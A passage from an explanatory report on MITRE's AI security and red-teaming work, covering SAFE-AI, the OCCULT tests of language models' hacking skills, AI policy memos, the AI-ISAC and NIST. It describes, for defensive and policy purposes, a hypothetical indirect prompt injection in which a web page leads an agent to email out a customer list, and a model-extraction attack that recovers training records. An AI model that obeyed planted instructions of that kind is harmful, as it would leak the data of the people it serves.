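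*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming lacks formal procedures, mature tools and proper imitation of real adversaries, all of which are common in ordinary cybersecurity. MITRE's red-teaming guide and Caldera are attempts to fill those gaps. CSET (2025), a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that even with good tools, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) similarly describes red-teamed systems as "safer" in the areas tested, rather than "safe".

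### SAFE-AI

Once a red team knows how an attack works, the federal agency has to choose a defense, generally from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls such as limits on who can use a system. NIST had not yet revised the catalogue for AI when *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) came out in April 2025. The guide matches threats from ATLAS to the existing controls so that agencies can keep using their familiar procedures.

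The guide divides an AI system into four elements: its environment (including networks and storage), its software platform, its model, and its training data. For each threat, it lists the controls that apply to each element and the risk that remains. It also gives security assessors questions to ask and sample answers.

Suppose a tax agency trains a model further on taxpayers' records. Kressel and colleagues advise treating the model itself as sensitive, because an extraction attack might recover the records. An assessor used to ordinary software might require the agency to protect the database but let it copy the model to a less secure computer.

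SAFE-AI covers only security, not fairness, explainability or reliability. It is also guidance, with no trial to show whether assessors who use it catch more problems.

### OCCULT: can a language model hack?

MITRE also tests what AI can do for an attacker. Its OCCULT project began in spring 2024, when most tests of models' hacking skills were isolated exercises or puzzles from hacking competitions. MITRE wanted to measure the skills an intruder needs in a real operation, such as moving through a network and stealing passwords. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), the team also wanted to know how well a model performed each task and how easily a defender could detect it.

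Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues (2025) tried the approach with three prototype tests in *OCCULT*. In one, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, correctly answered more than 90 percent of multiple-choice questions on offensive hacking, the first model to do so in their tests. They also had models act as attackers inside CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network, where Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral models did markedly better than earlier models.

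The simulation is the more informative method, because a model may be able to describe what a hacking tool does but not use it. For example, in an earlier study by the research organization RAND, participants generally struggled with hacking tasks even with help from AI, and the benefit from AI was not statistically significant.

OCCULT's scores are now out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people with no special expertise. OCCULT's design is still useful because a simulated network can test newer agents too. In August 2025 the OCCULT team said it planned to add more models and share its tools and findings.

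### What outsiders can check

Anyone can read MITRE's assurance process, apply SAFE-AI to a system or download Caldera, but MITRE's results are much harder to check because outsiders do not have the robot, the microscope's altered images or the full reports on either. OCCULT is easier to check in principle because it tested models that anyone can download, but repeating its network tests would also require access to CyberLayer.

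There appears to be no published independent evaluation of the assurance process or the lab. MITRE's *AI Assurance* states that the lab "sets the gold standard" in its field but does not compare it with other labs. The Pentagon framework borrows many ideas from the 2024 process, which suggests that some defense officials found them useful, but the two papers share an author, so this is not an independent test. A better test would be to have two teams assess the same systems, one using MITRE's process and the other its usual methods, and see which missed more of the faults that appeared later.

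MITRE has good reasons to keep some results private, because it handles sensitive and proprietary data and a detailed report on an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. Yet MITRE also wants red teams to be open about the risks they find, and in its 2024 memo it calls for public reports on the government's AI tests "where appropriate."

MITRE did both in the microscope pilot by describing the fault without naming the company. It could also publish, without identifying its customers, how many systems it has tested, how many had serious faults, and how many of those faults the owners fixed.

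## What has MITRE advised on AI policy, and how is it tied to NIST?

MITRE's testing methods are voluntary, but in 2024 MITRE advised the government to make some of them compulsory and to set up national bodies for testing AI and sharing reports of attacks. The government has since adopted some similar ideas, mostly in weaker or different forms. Meanwhile, MITRE has taken on more AI work for NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

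### Advice to NIST

In June 2023 Charles Clancy and colleagues at MITRE published *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security*. It is the first resource listed in *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation*, a 2024 MITRE memo for the next president.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST several AI tasks, including writing guidelines for red-teaming. NIST asked the public for advice, and MITRE (2024) responded by urging the agency to fit the tasks into a single framework. MITRE suggested modeling it on NIST's own Cybersecurity Framework, which helps organizations decide which security risks to deal with first.

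MITRE also recommended that red teams work alongside a system's developers and defenders during development. A red team would study the system, plan an attack, carry it out and measure the effects. For an agency's benefits chatbot, for instance, the team might first find out where outsiders can feed it text. It could then plan to extract another person's file, try to do so, and assess how such a leak would affect the agency.

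MITRE warned NIST not to rely on red-teaming alone, partly because generative AI may have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. A red-team exercise can also show that an attack works without showing what happened inside the model, which makes it harder to know whether a fix will stop similar attacks.

For incidents, MITRE suggested community meetings, anonymous reports within a trusted group, and public reports. It offered its work on ATLAS as a "valuable model for NIST."

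### The July 2024 memos

MITRE wrote its next recommendations for whoever won the 2024 presidential election. In its memo on red-teaming, MITRE made four:

1. Require independent parties to red-team high-risk AI before a federal agency buys it, and again while the agency is using it. NIST or another agency would write standards that made red-teaming mandatory for the government and relevant contractors.
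2. Red-team the government's own AI throughout its life, and keep an "AI bill of materials" that records where each model and its data came from.
3. Publish test reports where appropriate, and create a National AI Center of Excellence with an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) inside it.
4. Find red-teaming experts in government and industry who can test systems independently, as part of a wider effort to gather intelligence on AI science and technology.

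The Center of Excellence would collect good practice, turn it into federal standards, and house the offices that oversee red-teaming. MITRE suggested that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversee it for the intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency for the Pentagon, and a joint group from NIST and the Commerce Department for everyone else.

Organizations use an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, to warn each other about threats. Industries such as finance, water and healthcare already have them. With an AI-ISAC, a bank that found a poisoned document in its AI assistant could report the attack, and a hospital using the same assistant could check its own files that day.

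The memo on regulation has nine recommendations and goes well beyond security. MITRE wanted the government to require its four-step assurance process and an AI Assurance Plan. It also proposed an executive order on audit trails that would require developers to disclose their training data and the models their systems were built on. For AI that acts independently, MITRE preferred shared research methods to limits on progress toward artificial general intelligence. Risky experiments would follow rules like the biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs.

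The two memos contradict each other on whether an AI-ISAC already existed. In the red-teaming memo, MITRE asks the government to create one within a year. In the regulation memo, written the same month, it asks the government to support the "recently established" AI-ISAC. The federal center did not exist in 2024, and officials were still discussing how to set it up in 2026.

### The fate of the AI-ISAC

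The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would set it up. MITRE had wanted it inside a new Center of Excellence. Other industries had used ISACs for years, so the plan's similarity to MITRE's proposal does not show that MITRE influenced it.

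Progress was slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the agency that sponsors the CVE program, called the proposal "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were trying not to duplicate groups that companies already ran. The technology industry already has its own ISAC, IT-ISAC, whose *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centers.

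In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate clearinghouse for software flaws. It opened in July as Gold Eagle, the White House (2026) announced. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes it as mirroring the AI-ISAC proposal, though the two would do different jobs. If an AI model finds a flaw in a hospital's database software, Gold Eagle can confirm it, merge duplicate reports and help get a patch to the hospital. An AI-ISAC would also share news of attacks on the hospital's AI.

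Gold Eagle sends out its findings through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University and leaves existing disclosure programs in place. It is not a channel for reporting attacks in progress, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that it was unclear at launch how Gold Eagle would work with existing information-sharing groups.

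In October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. On November 12 the task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to a Reuters story summarized in EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that the administration had also left CISA out of public discussions of the task force. The omission may not help the AI-ISAC, a center that CISA had been working on and that does not appear to have opened.

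In October 2024, without waiting for the government, MITRE started its own AI Incident Sharing initiative, built around ATLAS, with more than 15 companies. MITRE (2024) said the initiative would let members share information about attacks and accidents quickly and with some protection. A government center could still help, because federal agencies could use it to warn companies about threats that no company had seen.

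### Testing and purchasing rules

MITRE's main proposal, independent red-teaming before purchase, has made less progress. Trump's June 2026 order lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The scheme is voluntary, and the order bars using it to create a licensing requirement (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

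MITRE's proposal would cover different systems from the June order. A modest model that sorts disability claims could not be used to hack a bank, so the order would not cover it. But the model could wrongly deny thousands of people their benefits, and an agency might well class it as high-risk. The order's ban on licensing applies to developing and releasing models, so it would not stop an agency from requiring an independent test before buying one.

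Defense purchasing rules have moved somewhat closer to MITRE's position. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 has a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains that the act requires security frameworks that include continuous monitoring and incident reporting procedures. Both fit MITRE's advice to keep checking a system after buying it.

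In March 2024, before MITRE wrote its memos, the White House budget office told civilian agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that could affect people's safety or rights. In an October 2026 letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds were still urging the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Their letter suggests that independent testing had not become a general requirement.

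### MITRE's work for NIST

MITRE's oldest formal tie to NIST is the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which it has run since 2014. The center supports a NIST program in which companies and government engineers build sample security systems that others can copy. NIST was therefore already one of MITRE's sponsors when MITRE advised it on AI in February 2024.

In the same response, MITRE offered its assurance methods to the US AI Safety Institute, a new NIST body for testing advanced models. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity* links the change to a broader move away from AI safety and toward competition with China. CAISI evaluates American and foreign models and has voluntary testing agreements with several developers.

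The name may change again, because a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST, with the same initials. One of its jobs would be to help companies and agencies share information about AI risks, much as MITRE had proposed for the AI-ISAC.

In December 2025 NIST announced that it was investing $20 million in two AI centers run by MITRE. NIST said the agreement builds on CAISI's partnerships with industry but did not describe any joint project between CAISI and MITRE. The investment is less than 1 percent of MITRE's annual revenue, but the centers give MITRE a larger role in developing AI for industry.

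| Center | Purpose | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economic Security Center for U.S. Manufacturing Productivity | AI agents and robots that help American factories make customized products at competitive prices | Use AI to raise drone production capacity tenfold in two years |
| AI Economic Security Center to Secure U.S. Critical Infrastructure from Cyberthreats | AI agents that detect and repair cyberattacks on power grids, water plants, hospitals and similar systems | Detect and respond to attacks at very high speed |

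In August 2026 NIST made the centers part of the Genesis Mission, a White House program to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Each center's project is a two-year sprint. The drones are for civilian and military use, and NIST hopes other industries can copy the methods.

NIST did not give a starting figure for the drone target, so a tenfold increase could mean going from 100 drones a month to 1,000, or from 10,000 to 100,000. The target is also for the capacity to build drones, which could grow without anyone buying more of them.

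The centers mark a shift in MITRE's AI work. Its 2024 papers were mainly about finding faults in AI before people relied on it, whereas NIST wants the centers to "drive the development and adoption" of AI agents. The work still includes assurance, since NIST expects the centers to develop ways of evaluating technology and to reduce the risks of insecure AI. MITRE (2025) plans to use ATLAS, its AI lab and the Federal AI Sandbox. However, the only numerical target NIST has announced for either center is for increasing drone production.

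The infrastructure center will need assurance as much as any system MITRE has tested. If an agent at a water plant mistook routine maintenance for an attack and disconnected the pumps, it would cause the outage it was meant to prevent, perhaps before an operator could step in. A useful target would therefore cover false alarms as well as speed.

Most of the people CyberScoop contacted about the centers supported more cooperation between government and industry. Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, worried that technologists would design the work without the people who run power and water systems, who would have to answer to Congress if something failed. Brian Abe of MITRE said industry partners would take part and that the aim was to have a major impact within three years.

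### Two ways to classify attacks

NIST also classifies attacks on AI, and on November 9, 2026, it released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on AI agents (NIST, 2026). The draft calls these agents "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", but it covers the kind of agents companies use now as well as machines that surpass human abilities.

The taxonomy overlaps with ATLAS, but NIST arranges attacks by concept, while ATLAS follows what an attacker does.

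| | NIST's draft taxonomy | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | By type of machine learning, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge | By the attacker's goal at each step and the method used |
| Evidence | Published research, conversations with experts and NIST's own research | Real incidents, exercises and research demonstrations |
| Main use | Giving standards writers and engineers a common language | Planning tests and tracing attacks |

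Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page so that a company's AI agent reads them and emails out the customer list. An engineer using NIST's categories would note that the attack comes after training, that its goal is to steal private data, and that the attacker needs to control a web page but doesn't need to know how the model works. An investigator using ATLAS would record an indirect prompt injection followed by data theft through one of the agent's tools.

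The engineer's description helps decide which kinds of attacker a system must withstand, while the investigator's description helps find the step at which to stop a particular attacker. A large agency would probably want both, but it would then have to keep track of two sets of terms.

NIST's draft taxonomy gives the government its own common set of terms. NIST wants the taxonomy to inform other standards and is taking comments until December 18, 2026. In its red-teaming memo, MITRE had suggested that the government consider whether the AI security community could unite around common methods and standards such as ATLAS.

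### How independent is MITRE's advice?

MITRE cannot lobby, has no owners and develops no products to sell. It says this legal position leaves its policy work "free from political or commercial pressures."

This does protect it from some conflicts of interest. A company that sells AI models may prefer easy tests, and one that sells testing software may want a law that makes people buy it. MITRE gives away ATLAS and its assurance process, so rivals can use both. It also proposed drawing red-teamers from government and industry, which would let other organizations do the work. And it warned NIST about the limits of red-teaming, which an organization that only wanted to sell more of it would be unlikely to do.

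MITRE is a nonprofit, but it may still want more work because it depends on federal agencies for its income. It laid off staff in 2025 when they ordered less. Several of its proposals would increase demand for things it already does. It recommended mandatory red-teaming, an assurance process it had designed, a national network of labs modeled on its own, and a national incident database like ATLAS. An agency that sponsors one of MITRE's centers could assign it much of the resulting work without a competition.

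None of this makes the advice wrong. An organization that has tested AI for years is likely to recommend testing and the methods it knows, but MITRE is poorly placed to judge alone whether another method would work better.

A tester also has to be independent of the buyer. MITRE has no stake in a vendor's sales, but the agency that wants the system may be paying for the test. If officials have promised Congress the system by spring, they will not welcome a report that it needs another year. MITRE's proposed oversight offices could help if they received the results directly rather than through the officials buying the system.

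MITRE could also be more open about its own position. When it recommends the four-step assurance process in the regulation memo, it does not mention that it designed the steps, although it lists the original paper at the end. In its 2024 response to NIST, MITRE introduced itself as the operator of several FFRDCs without mentioning that NIST sponsors one of them. NIST knew this, but other readers of the public response might not have.
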